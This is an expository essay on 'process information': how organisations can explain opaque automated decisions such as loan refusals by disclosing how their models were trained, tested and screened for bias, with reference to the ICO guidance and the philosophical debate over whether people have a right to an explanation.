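# Explaining opaque decision systems by how they were trained, tested and screened

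## Opaque decision systems and the idea of process information

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps staff make them. Lenders use such software to judge whether a borrower will repay, and tax authorities use it to pick out returns that look fraudulent. It is usually built around a trained model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. These systems are often opaque, meaning that the people they affect cannot learn the internal logic that turns facts about them into a result. The organisation may keep that logic secret, or it may be too complex for them to follow.

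One response is for the organisation to disclose how it made and checked the model, rather than explain the model's internal logic. It describes what data went into training, how well the model did in tests, and what faults the engineers looked for. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, a researcher in technology policy, named this "process information" in 2017 and classed it as a kind of explanation. Whether it explains anything depends in part on what the term covers and on how much an organisation can withhold while still appearing to disclose.

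### From past loans to a refusal

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, contrast trained models with earlier rule-based programs. In a rule-based program, explicit logic turns inputs, such as the details of a card payment, into an output, such as a fraud warning. Anyone able to read the program can read the rule. To train a model, engineers supply past inputs with the correct outputs, and a learning algorithm fits a function that links the two. The resulting logic is implicit and is not arranged for people to read.

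In an invented example, a lender has records of 100,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, along with twenty facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debts and years at the current address. The engineers set 20,000 records aside and train a neural network on the other 80,000. The network multiplies the inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats these steps layer after layer, and the last layer produces an estimated probability of default.

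The weights start out arbitrary, so the estimates are useless at first. The training program compares the estimates with the known outcomes, calculates which way to move each weight to shrink the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. No one writes a rule about debt or income, so any such rule is spread across the weights.

The engineers then run the finished model on the 20,000 records that played no part in training. A large network can nearly memorise its training cases, so success on those cases is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. The lender has decided to refuse anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 15%. Suppose the model puts defaulters above that line and repayers below it in 18,000 of the 20,000 held-out cases. Its accuracy is then 90%. As Edwards and Veale point out, a system that reaches 90% on unseen test data should,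 in a simple case, fail at least 10% of the time on new data, and it usually fails more often because the world it models keeps changing.

An applicant now asks for a loan. The network returns 19%, and the lender refuses her.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, describe a woman in just this position. She cannot easily find out whether her data contained an error or what would improve her chances next time, and it is harder still for her to prove that the system unlawfully discriminates against her. Each of these requires different information. To spot an error, she has to see the data about herself. To improve her chances, she has to know how the model treats cases close to her own. To prove discrimination, somebody has to compare many cases, because a single refusal will usually show no trace of it. Edwards and Veale note that biased behaviour may become apparent only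 across the whole body of users. The lender is well placed to make this comparison because it has files of past applications, and a report of the comparison is process information.

### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, separated three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a lender treats its model as a trade secret or fears that applicants who knew the logic would game it. The second is lack of expertise, since most borrowers do not have the specialised skills to read code and statistics. The third is complexity. A model that weighs many variables at once does not work in steps that a person could follow, even a trained engineer with full access.

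If its network used two variables, the lender could plot every past borrower as a point on a sheet of paper and draw a line to separate the accepted from the refused. With twenty variables, each divided into only ten bands, there are 10^20 possible combinations. Computer scientists call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Edwards and Veale add that the model makes it worse by combining the variables in many interdependent ways in parallel.

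The remedy depends on the source of the opacity. An order to disclose can overcome secrecy, and plain language or a hired expert can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Neither remedy works for complexity. If a lender published every weight in its network, an applicant would understand little more about its decision than she did before.

Much of the appeal of process information is that it avoids the problem of complexity. The model's weights are beyond ordinary description, but the engineers can describe in ordinary sentences how they made the model, which involved perhaps a few dozen choices and tests. Process information also avoids some of the problem of secrecy, since the lender can publish a test result without revealing the model, though the source of the training data may itself be a commercial secret. It helps much less with lack of expertise. Most borrowers would find a table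 of error rates by age group no easier to understand than a diagram of the network, and the table may be more misleading because it looks as though anyone could read it.

### Who owes an account to whom

People who ask for disclosure usually want accountability, but disclosure can easily happen without it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the lender is the actor, and the forum may be a court, a regulator, the public or the applicant herself. A lender that posts a technical document on its website and answers no questions about it has been transparent, but on this definition it has not yet been held to account.

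The word "conduct" is important in the definition because only the lender, not the neural network, has conduct to justify. The lender chose the data, set the cut-off, and decided which tests to run and which to skip. An account of the internal logic would describe what the model computes, whereas process information describes what the lender did, including what it neglected. Process information may well be more useful to a regulator deciding whether to fine someone, even if a perfect account of the logic were available.

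Forums also differ in what information they can use. Edwards and Veale doubt that giving individuals rights to information will do much to control these systems, and would put more effort into empowering regulators and civil-society bodies to review the accuracy, lack of bias and integrity of a system as a whole. Such bodies can ask for test records and know how to use them, while an applicant who has just been refused a loan probably wants to know about her own file.

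### Process information among other explanations

Edwards and Veale divide explanations into two broad classes. A model-centric explanation gives information about the model as a whole and is the same for everyone the model is used to assess. A subject-centric explanation starts from one case. (In their 2018 article they call the two "model-based" and "subject-based".) Process information belongs to the model-centric class, which has five members. For the lender, they are roughly as follows.

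- Setup information covers the intentions behind the modelling, the family of model and the settings that the engineers fixed before training. The lender wants to predict default within two years, and it uses a neural network of a stated size.
- Training metadata consists of summaries and descriptions of the training data, where the data came from, and what the model predicts. Here that means 80,000 loans from the lender's own books, with the dates, regions and share of defaults.
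- Performance metrics describe how well the model predicts on unseen data, with breakdowns for important subgroups. The lender would report 90% overall, and perhaps a lower figure for borrowers under 25.
- Estimated global logics are simplified and averaged accounts of how inputs become outputs, such as a ranking of the variables by importance. They are incomplete by definition. If one of them were complete, the lender could use it in place of the complex model.
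- Process information, in the authors' words, is "how the model was tested, trained, or screened for undesirable properties".

This grouping is broader than what computer scientists usually mean by explaining a model, which is closer to the estimated logics alone. Edwards and Veale deliberately broaden it because, citing work by Jatinder Singh and colleagues, they see machine learning as one part of a larger process and argue that an explanation should include the surrounding context. They also count research on procedural regularity as model-centric explanation. Procedural regularity means that an organisation applied one fixed rule, chosen in advance, to everyone.

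They acknowledge that the whole class is limited because everyone receives the same information, which can be only so detailed, practical and relevant for any one person. They expect that individuals will mostly need something more.

A subject-centric explanation starts from a query, which may be a real applicant's record or an invented one, and describes how the model behaves at and near that point. The boundary between accepted and refused applicants may be unmanageably complex across twenty dimensions but still fairly simple near one applicant. The lender could then tell her that if her debts had been £9,000 instead of £12,000, with everything else unchanged, the estimate would have fallen below 15%. Since the query can be invented, people with access to the model could get this kind of information before they apply. The explanation can show her how to improve her chances, but not whether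 the lender ever compared the treatment of men and women.

From here on, process information includes training data and test results. The list of five, read strictly, keeps these separate: "how the model was tested" would cover only the method of the test, and the 90% would fall under performance metrics. That separation is hard to maintain in practice, because a description of a test is incomplete without the result, which nobody can interpret without knowing the method. An account of how the engineers trained a model can also hardly avoid mentioning the data they used. The term also covers the settings fixed before training, since they are part of how the lender trained the model. The intentions behind the system are a borderline case, closer to what some philosophers call design publicity, which means making public a system's goal, how the designers turned the goal into something measurable,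 and how well the system meets it. The term excludes estimated global logics and everything subject-centric.

### The British guidance

Official guidance also uses the wider sense. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the British data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, jointly wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* for organisations that use AI to make decisions about individuals. Its first part covers the basic concepts. In that part, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based explanations, which concern the governance of a system across its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which concern what happened in one particular decision. It names six types of explanation and divides each into process-based and outcome-based explanations.

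| Type | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation set up the system so that staff can extract reasons from it | Which factors drove this result, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who did what in design and deployment, and who answers for the whole | How to request a human review, and whom to contact |
| Data | Where training and test data came from, how staff checked their quality, how they split them | Which data went into this decision, and from which sources |
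| Fairness | Measures against bias, and the results of fairness tests | Whether similar people received the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How the organisation measures accuracy, reliability, security and robustness; overall accuracy in testing | Assurance that the system ran reliably in this case; test results displayed beside the output |
| Impact | How the organisation considered the likely effects and plans to monitor them | What the decision means for this person, and what might have changed it |

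The ICO's process column includes training data, fairness results and test accuracy, as does the wider sense of process information. The column is broader in other respects, because it also covers reporting lines, monitoring plans and the division of labour between supplier and customer, much of which concerns the organisation more than the model.

The two schemes also use different criteria. Edwards and Veale sort information by whether it is about the whole model or a single case, while the ICO sorts it by whether it concerns the organisation's conduct or the result of a decision. The two classifications usually match, but there are exceptions. A ranking of variables describes the whole model but nobody's conduct, and an assurance that the system ran reliably on the day concerns one case but describes how the operation went.

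The ICO says process-based explanations are about "demonstrating that you have followed good governance processes". A weakness of this definition is that it assumes the processes were good. If the lender discloses that it never tested its model for bias, a regulator would find that information about the process very useful, but it does not demonstrate good governance. A neutral definition, under which process information can reveal poor conduct as readily as careful conduct, serves a forum better.

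The same guidance is more helpful on audiences. It distinguishes the staff who pass a decision on, the people affected by it (particularly children and vulnerable groups), and the auditors or outside reviewers who monitor the system, and notes that each may need a different level of detail. Organisations are not expected to give everybody all six types.

As of December 2026, no later document has replaced this guidance, but its standing is unsettled. Its second part, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice*, makes clear that it never had the force of a statutory code. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 and changed the British rules on automated decisions, and the ICO marked the joint guidance as under review. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March 2026, will replace an earlier text on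 that subject, not the joint guidance. The ICO's *Technology*, which lists guidance in preparation, does not include the joint guidance either. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when the ICO called for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026, it still named "explaining decisions made with AI" among the guidance it was building on.

Some kind of replacement is probably coming. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects the code in 2027. The ICO's *Our plan of action* says the code will cover transparency, explainability, bias and redress. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance on automated decisions in summer 2026, but the regulator's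 own list gives winter, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report of 13 November on online advertising, still refers to both the guidance and the code as forthcoming. The ICO's functions passed to a new body on 30 September, according to the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), although the new body has kept the old initials.

### Borderline cases

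Definitions of this kind look clean until someone tries to sort real disclosures with them. Five cases give trouble.

Source code is the most confusing because the phrase covers several things. In a rule-based program, the code is the internal logic, such as a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. The lender's neural network comes with two programs and a data file. The training program is the most exact form of process information, since it specifies how the engineers split the records, how large they made the network and when they stopped training. The other program runs the finished model and contains little besides multiplication and addition. The internal logic is in the data file, which holds the network's weights. A lender could therefore truthfully say it had published all its code without revealing any of the internal logic.

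None of this is much use to the applicant. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO's draft tells organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works". That is sound advice for a letter to a borrower, but an expert witness would want the code.

The ICO lists the overall accuracy rate from testing as process-based content. Under the outcome-based heading, it also tells organisations to show the results of cross-validation, a method of repeated testing on held-out data, in the interface that delivers a decision. The same figure can therefore fall under both headings. Classifying a figure by what it describes, regardless of where it is printed, resolves the overlap. The lender's 90% describes a test on 20,000 past loans, so it is process information even when printed at the foot of the refusal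 letter. The ICO itself acknowledges that an organisation may not be able to guarantee accuracy for an individual. The 19% that the network returned for the applicant is not process information, because it is an output about her.

A chart of variable importance might show debts as the longest bar, income next, and years at the address far behind. One common way to draw it is to shuffle one column of the test records at a time, so that every borrower gets somebody else's debts, for example, and measure how far accuracy falls. Engineers produce such charts during testing and print them next to the test results, but the charts are rough pictures of the internal logic, not process information. Edwards and Veale list importance scores under estimated global logics. The distinction is harder to draw if the lender made the chart for a purpose, such as checking whether postcode was acting as a stand-in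 for ethnicity. The lender's statement that it checked for this, and its account of what it then did, are process information, but the chart is still a picture of the logic.

A quality mark may offer little information to classify. Edwards and Veale mention the voluntary certification schemes and privacy seals for which European data protection law provides. A seal on the lender's website means that some body checked something against some standard. This counts as process information if the check concerned the model, but nearly all the detail is in the published criteria and the assessor's report. If those are public, a determined reader can use them to learn something substantial. The seal gives no information about how the model was trained or tested if the assessor looked only at the company's paperwork.

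The refusal letter is mostly not process information. "Your existing debts are high in relation to your income" is subject-centric and outcome-based, even though a long process lies behind it. The same letter may name a person to contact for a human review, which the ICO counts as outcome-based responsibility information. It may also close with an assurance that the lender regularly tests its scoring for fairness, which is process information. Since most documents will contain several kinds of information, it seems best to classify statements rather than whole documents.

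### What "we tested for bias" can mean

Classifying a statement as process information does not show how much it reveals. The lender's closing assurance, for example, could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. The five levels of disclosure below, applied to the lender's case, help to distinguish such claims. They are a provisional ranking devised for this purpose and have no official standing.

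1. That a check took place. The lender writes, "We tested for bias."
2. What the check was. The lender ran the finished model on the 20,000 held-out records and compared the approval rates of women and men.
3. The result. The model approved 60% of the men and 45% of the women.
4. What changed because of it. The engineers traced much of the gap to a variable recording breaks in employment, removed it and trained the model again. The model now approved 58% of men and 51% of women, and accuracy fell from 90% to 89%.
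5. The means to repeat the check. The lender gives an examiner the test records, the program that made the comparison, and access to the model.

The bare claim that the model was tested has some value because it commits the lender to a fact. If there was no test, the lender has made a false statement, and a forum may be able to punish the lender for it. But the claim is compatible with almost any test, including a bad one. Strictly, it falls short of Edwards and Veale's definition, which concerns *how* the model was tested and not merely *whether* it was. It still needs a place in the order, because an organisation can stop there and say that it has disclosed something.

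Once a regulator knows how the lender tested its model, it can criticize the method without knowing the result. It can object that the lender looked at sex but not age or ethnicity, or that the lender should have compared how often the model wrongly marks women and men as likely defaulters, as well as their approval rates. It may also notice that the held-out records come from people who received loans in the past, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of applicant the lender has always turned away.

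Readers need to know the method to interpret a result. The impact ratio, for example, is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If those rates are 45% and 60%, the ratio is 0.75. That figure alone does not show which groups were compared, which applicants were counted or which version of the model was tested. An organisation that wants to look open with little effort can publish the figure without the description needed to judge it.

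A record of what changed bears most directly on conduct in Bovens's sense, since it shows what the lender did once it knew of the gap. The change in the example moved the ratio to 0.88 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and people will differ over whether that was enough. "We changed nothing, because we considered the gap justified" is a disclosure at the same level and may be more informative. The forum can then examine a decision and ask the person responsible for reasons. The ICO's list covers some of this. For data, it includes the steps the organisation took to deal with quality problems it discovered, and for fairness, it includes the measures against bias and the results of testing.

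Once the forum can repeat the check, it no longer depends on the lender's word. An examiner who only reruns the same comparison will miss whatever it missed, but one who has the model and the records can usually run other comparisons too, such as by age if the records include it. This level also faces the most serious objections. The test records describe 20,000 real borrowers who have an interest in privacy, and free access to the model could let a competitor copy it.

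A disclosure can meet one level without meeting those below it. For example, a lender can report that it removed a variable "to improve fairness" without giving a test or a result. The level can also differ from one forum to another. The lender may give its regulator the means to repeat the whole check but tell the applicant only that it tested for bias. The applicant then has only that claim and whatever confidence she places in the regulator, whose findings she may never see.

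## Whether an account of the process explains a decision

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant the whole truth about its process, including where its 80,000 training records came from, how its engineers tested the network on the other 20,000, what gap they found between men and women, and what they did about it. It also lets an expert she trusts repeat the comparison. She may still want to know why the lender refused her, and it is debatable whether the lender has explained that.

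Whether an account of the process explains a decision depends largely on what the person asking means by "why". In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) distinguishes intentional, causal and normative explanations of an act. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved the person who acted. A causal explanation gives what caused the act, which need not be anyone's reason for it. For example, a woman may fail to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of the act.

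Information about how a system was trained, tested and screened is a poor causal explanation of why a lender refused one applicant. The same information applies to everyone the lender accepted, so it cannot show what set her apart from them. The case for calling it an explanation depends mostly on reading her question in the normative sense, as asking what could justify treating her this way.

### The argument from the making of the rules

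The argument comes down to three claims:

1. An organisation that judges people by rules owes them an account of why it uses those rules, as well as of what the rules are.
2. A description of the model's internal logic cannot supply that account.
3. The history of how people made the model can.

If all three hold, information about the process gives people something they have a claim to, and even a full understanding of the network could not replace it.

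Most of the support comes from *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), which separates two complaints about trained models that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but have no idea why the patterns behind them should hold. One example is a hiring study which found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in the job. Anyone could apply that rule, but it is much harder to say whether an employer should.

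Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue that existing laws and technical methods show what a model's rules are but leave people to rely on intuition to understand why those are the rules. Sometimes intuition is enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Patients with asthma had done better in the hospital records because they watched their breathing, came in early and received faster and more intensive treatment. Anyone with a passing knowledge of asthma could see that the model was wrong to treat it as a sign of lower risk.

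But suppose the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. A doctor could neither make sense of that link nor dismiss it as an accident of the data. People also accept intuitive explanations too easily. In another well-known case, researchers found that a program was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing about it they disagreed over which animal was in the snow, and had to look it up. The explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Since people use machine learning largely to find patterns they would not have guessed, strange cases of this sort are bound to be common.

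Selbst and Barocas think it would help to document the choices behind the model. An evaluator needs to know what the developers wanted, what limited them, how this shaped the model, and how staff use its output. One lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim leads to a different model. Lenders may also use the output differently. One creditor may automatically reject anybody with an estimated default risk above 50%, while a credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could even use accurate predictions of default to find people who will put up with a high interest rate, and an evaluator could condemn this without looking inside the model.

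Selbst and Barocas's main example is an imagined lawsuit. A lender scores applicants partly on social media data, journalists find that the model disproportionately refuses Black applicants, and some of them sue under American credit law. The lender has to show a business necessity for what it did. When asked what social media has to do with repaying a loan, the lender's engineer can only point to a connection in the data. Some legal scholars would accept only variables with an intuitive link to the outcome, and under their rule the lender would lose at this point. With documentation, the engineer could also show that her team had built the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data had narrowed the racial gap. Or she might show that more intuitive measures worked equally well but were very expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas do not say that either answer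 should win, and they find the one about cost harder to judge. They argue that a court could weigh these reasons, but could not have found them by examining the model.

### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) make a similar case from philosophy in *Transparency as design publicity*, where they treat a trained model as an artefact made for a purpose. A chair's purpose is to let someone sit comfortably without falling over, and this explains its legs and the shape of its seat. Loi and colleagues want organisations to explain models in the same way. They divide the task into parts and illustrate them with a stadium that is considering scanning faces at the entrance.

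- Value transparency covers the goal and the limits on its pursuit. The stadium wants to keep terrorists out, treat groups fairly and avoid too much disruption.
- Translation transparency covers the measures that stand in for the goal. The vendor might count a missed terrorist as exactly as bad as an innocent fan turned away, and so train the system for plain accuracy. It might define fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups.
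- Performance transparency covers the results on those measures, along with how the vendor tested the system and on what data.

A poor translation can make a system nearly useless. Suppose that 50,000 people attend a match and one of them is a terrorist. A system that never stops anyone is right about 49,999 of them, so it is 99.998% accurate. A vendor who trained for accuracy alone could end up with a system much like this one and still publish an excellent figure. A security expert who knew how the vendor had defined success would see the problem at once, without knowing how the system compares faces. Loi and colleagues expect such challenges. They require the organisation to state its justification openly enough for people to attack it, but not to persuade everyone.

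To move from justifying the system as a whole to justifying individual decisions, Loi and colleagues add consistency transparency, which is proof that the organisation applied the same rule to everyone. They then borrow an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that we should judge economic institutions by their general tendencies. If the institutions are just and officials run them impartially, each person's resulting share is also just. Loi and colleagues treat a model as such an institution. Its design goals take the place of Rawls's principles of justice, and its measured performance shows how far it meets them. If the goals and performance are defensible and the organisation uses the model consistently, they conclude, every resulting decision is justified, including those based on mistaken predictions.

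They imagine someone who accepts all this but asks for an exception in her own case. If the organisation makes an exception for her alone, it fails to show others equal respect. Their example is a hospital that allots scarce treatment by lottery until the head physician's son needs it. If the organisation makes the same exception for everyone who wants one, the model no longer achieves the goals that justified it.

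The claim that an account of the process explains a decision is the boldest anyone makes for process information, because it goes from facts about the process to a conclusion about one person's refusal.

### Counterfactual explanation as the rival

The main alternative is to tell the applicant the smallest change to her record that would have got her the loan, such as having £3,000 less debt. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these counterfactual explanations as a way to explain decisions without describing the model's inner workings. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

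Telling a person who was refused what change would have altered the decision clearly helps her get a better one, provided she can make that change. Selbst and Barocas doubt that it helps her much in contesting the decision, and note that Wachter and her colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it. Selbst and Barocas also complain that the approach takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the designers to the person refused.

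Loi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual does not show whether a lender should judge people by the factors it cites, and that it can either hide discrimination or wrongly suggest it. If a model disadvantages an ethnic group through postcodes, ethnicity will never appear in anyone's counterfactual. Conversely, a counterfactual may show that an applicant of another race would have got the loan. This looks like discrimination, but the designers may have included race to make the model's errors fall more evenly between groups. Only someone who knows why they included it, and how the error rates changed, can tell whether it was discriminatory.

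Neither a counterfactual nor process information is the better explanation for every purpose. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, define transparency as always being of something, to some audience, for some purpose. A counterfactual suits an applicant who plans to apply again. That applicant may well also want process information, which suits anyone asking whether the lender should be using the model at all.

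### Whether organisations owe reasons

The claim that organisations owe people reasons for their rules has considerable support. Binns, in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, starts from the premise that accountable decision-makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people concerned, and draws on the democratic ideal of public reason for the principles those justifications should appeal to. More recently, Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, criticise current methods for concentrating on how a system works when the people subject to its decisions need justifications.

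Vredenburgh gives the most developed argument that people need explanations. Large institutions concentrate power and disperse knowledge, and people often cannot avoid dealing with them. To protect themselves, people need to be able to influence the rules, adapt to them, and have mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy and argues that they require explanations. To adapt to the rules, people need causal explanations, such as what generally leads people to repay their loans. To influence the rules or challenge a decision, they need normative explanations, which state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it.

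The sharpest denial is Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that in most cases a right to an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than others of securing what people want from it. They apply this to explanations of a whole system as well as to explanations of single decisions, so an applicant could not escape the argument by asking for process information instead. They also ask why automated decisions should need more justification than comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy. They do accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. (European law does grant a right to "meaningful information" about some automated decisions, which the EU's highest court interpreted in 2025, but that does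 not settle whether there is a moral right behind it.)

Vredenburgh has a partial answer, based on the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the rejections might be unlawful discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Behm had evidence but no explanation, and the evidence was enough because his father had legal training. Most people in Behm's position would not have known what it meant. Similarly, a person who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is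 a doubtful measure.

This seems right, but it may not show that each individual needs the explanation. Vredenburgh accepts that most people could not use one unaided, and proposes experts who would advise them for free and notice patterns across many cases. With such experts in place, much of the information might as well go straight to them. Karlan and Kugelberg could accept something close to this, since anyone who looks for unjustified decisions on other people's behalf will need the test records. Their argument weakens the idea that a refused applicant has a personal right to see those records much more than it weakens the case for disclosing them to somebody.

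### Justification and explanation

A common objection is that this approach confuses justification with explanation. The lender may have excellent grounds for using its model without being able to explain why the model gave this applicant 19%, and a perfect explanation of that figure might not justify anything. Loi and colleagues would reply that a design explanation is a genuine explanation, though more abstract than a description of the mechanism, just as a chair's purpose explains its shape. In Vredenburgh's terms, too, giving the reasons for a rule is one way to explain a decision made under it.

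How detailed the account is matters more than whether it is called an explanation. The history of the lender's model can explain why it predicts defaults and not profits, why it uses twenty facts about each borrower, and why the cut-off is 15%, because people chose these things and can give their reasons. The training program settled how heavily the network weighs debts against years at an address, and the only available reason for that weighting is that it reduced the error on past loans. So the model's history explains the choices that people made, but mostly does not explain the patterns that the program found. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will defy both intuition and documentation, and they recommend documentation as a complement to explaining a model's internals, not as a replacement.

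The claim that the internal logic cannot show whether the rules are justified is also too strong. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government program for identifying people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Many claimants had seasonal or insecure work, so the program wrongly treated them as earning during months when they had no income and were claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what was wrong and correct their own debt notices. Knowing that the program averaged their income was more useful to them than a history of its development would have been. Process information matters most when a system's method cannot be explained so simply.

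Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, points out that an organisation can be open about its training data and still be unable to explain any particular decision. He thinks that no machine-learning system should make a decision that needs explaining, such as the refusal of a loan. He argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write an ordinary program instead. But this last step does not seem to follow. A lender may know that debts and income are acceptable considerations, and that religion is not, without knowing how much weight to give debts and income, which is what the training is meant to find.

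### The argument from reliability

Another defence of process information does not depend on its explaining anything. In a 2019 article on medical AI, the ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors routinely rely on treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. The evidence that the drugs worked was good enough. London argued that we should likewise ask for careful proof that a medical model is accurate, and not insist on understanding how it works.

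Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offered a theory in support of this in 2021. According to their computational reliabilism, a person is entitled to believe the output of a computer process that usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability includes checks that the software does what its designers intended, tests of whether it still works when conditions vary, its past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. Nearly all of this is process information. An applicant who had it would have good reason to believe the 19%, on much the same grounds as a patient has for believing that a pill will work.

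The comparison with drugs is less favourable than it looks, because a clinical trial measures the effect of using a drug. Researchers give the drug to some patients, withhold it from others and compare the results. A test on held-out records measures only how well a model predicts what happened under past practice. If researchers had tested the pneumonia model on further patients from the same hospital, those with asthma would again have done well, and the test would have confirmed the pattern. A hospital that then sent such patients home as low-risk would have withheld the treatment that had kept the earlier ones alive. A lender could come closer to a real trial by granting loans to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

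A doctor also prescribes a drug for the patient's benefit, and the patient can decline it, whereas a lender uses its model for its own benefit. The model's accuracy in predicting default gives the lender a reason to use it, but the applicant could accept that it is accurate and still think it unfair to judge her by, say, a break in employment to raise children. Durán and Jongsma accept a version of this point. In their view, reliability entitles a doctor to believe a result, but the doctor must still deliberate about what to do with it.

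### Two identical models

A case where only the process differs helps to test these positions. Suppose two lenders use copies of the same network, with the same weights and the same cut-off. Before using its copy, the careful lender decided how large a gap between the results for men and women it would tolerate, and that it would abandon the model if the gap were larger. It then compared the results, and the model passed, so the lender changed nothing. The careless lender installed its copy without making this comparison. An applicant who applies to both lenders gets a score of 19% from each, and both refuse her.

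Any account of the internal logic will be the same for both refusals, and so will any counterfactual. If process information explains refusals, then one of them seems to have an explanation that the other lacks, although the same calculation produced both. Someone who thinks that explaining a decision means describing what produced it will say that the screening explains nothing, because it did not change any weights.

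Screening can help explain why a lender uses a particular model, but not why the model decides against a particular applicant. Suppose a careful lender and a careless one use the same model. The careful lender would have dropped the model if screening had found a large gap, so its applicants face the model partly because it passed. The careless lender would have used the model whatever the result.

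The screening makes a larger difference to how far the lenders' conduct can be defended. The careful lender had grounds for thinking its model acceptable, while the careless lender was lucky that its copy was. If a regulator now runs the same comparison on the careless lender's copy and it passes, there is equal evidence for both copies. The careless lender may then rely on its copy in future, but it is still open to blame for having used it to judge people before it was tested.

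The argument from the making of the rules therefore conflates whether a rule is justified with how the lender behaved. A test result can help to justify a rule regardless of who obtained it or when, so it is evidence about the model as it stands and not really part of its history. What the lender knew, and when, is part of that history and bears on the lender's conduct. An applicant who wants to know whether the rule is fair should ask for the test result, and one who wants to hold the lender responsible should also ask for its date.

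### A flawless process and a wrong refusal

Suppose the lender had decent aims, sound data and honest tests, and applies the model to everyone alike, but it refused an applicant who would have repaid the loan. Suppose also that 1,200 of the model's 2,000 mistakes on the 20,000 held-out records involved people like her, who repaid although the model put them above the cut-off. The lender knew in advance that it would refuse some such people, but not which ones.

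Loi and colleagues nonetheless consider her refusal justified. They cannot easily rely on Rawls here, because *A Theory of Justice* distinguishes procedures that have a separate standard for the right result from those that do not. A fair bet has no such standard, so any outcome is fair. A criminal trial does have one, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. Rawls therefore counts the conviction of an innocent person as an injustice, even if the trial was properly conducted and nobody is to blame. A loan decision looks rather like a trial if there is a fact about whether the applicant would have repaid.

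Loi and colleagues have a possible reply, since they stress that many of these predictions concern free choices that people have yet to make. On some views of free will, there was no fact yet about whether she would repay when the lender made its decision, so the lender could not have been wrong about it. But it would be better not to rest a theory of lending on the metaphysics of free will. A more modest defence is that an innocent defendant has a right to be acquitted, whereas a reliable borrower has no comparable right to this lender's money. That has some force for loans, though Vredenburgh notes that American law treats credit as an entitlement and requires reasons for every refusal. The defence has almost no force where a tax authority uses a model to accuse people of fraud, because the return was already either honest or not, and a false accusation harms the person accused.

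A borrower may have a different complaint that does not depend on the prediction being wrong. Behrends, Basl and Grant argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The lender's records can show that it thought hard about borrowers as a population, but it is less clear whether they can show that anyone gave her proper consideration.

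Finally, somebody may have typed £12,000 when her debts were £7,000. The lender would then have applied its rule consistently to the recorded figures, but refused her a loan when other people with debts of £7,000 got theirs. Loi and colleagues' defence does not cover this mistake, which can be found only by checking her own file, not from any description of the training or testing.

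## What disclosure of training shows

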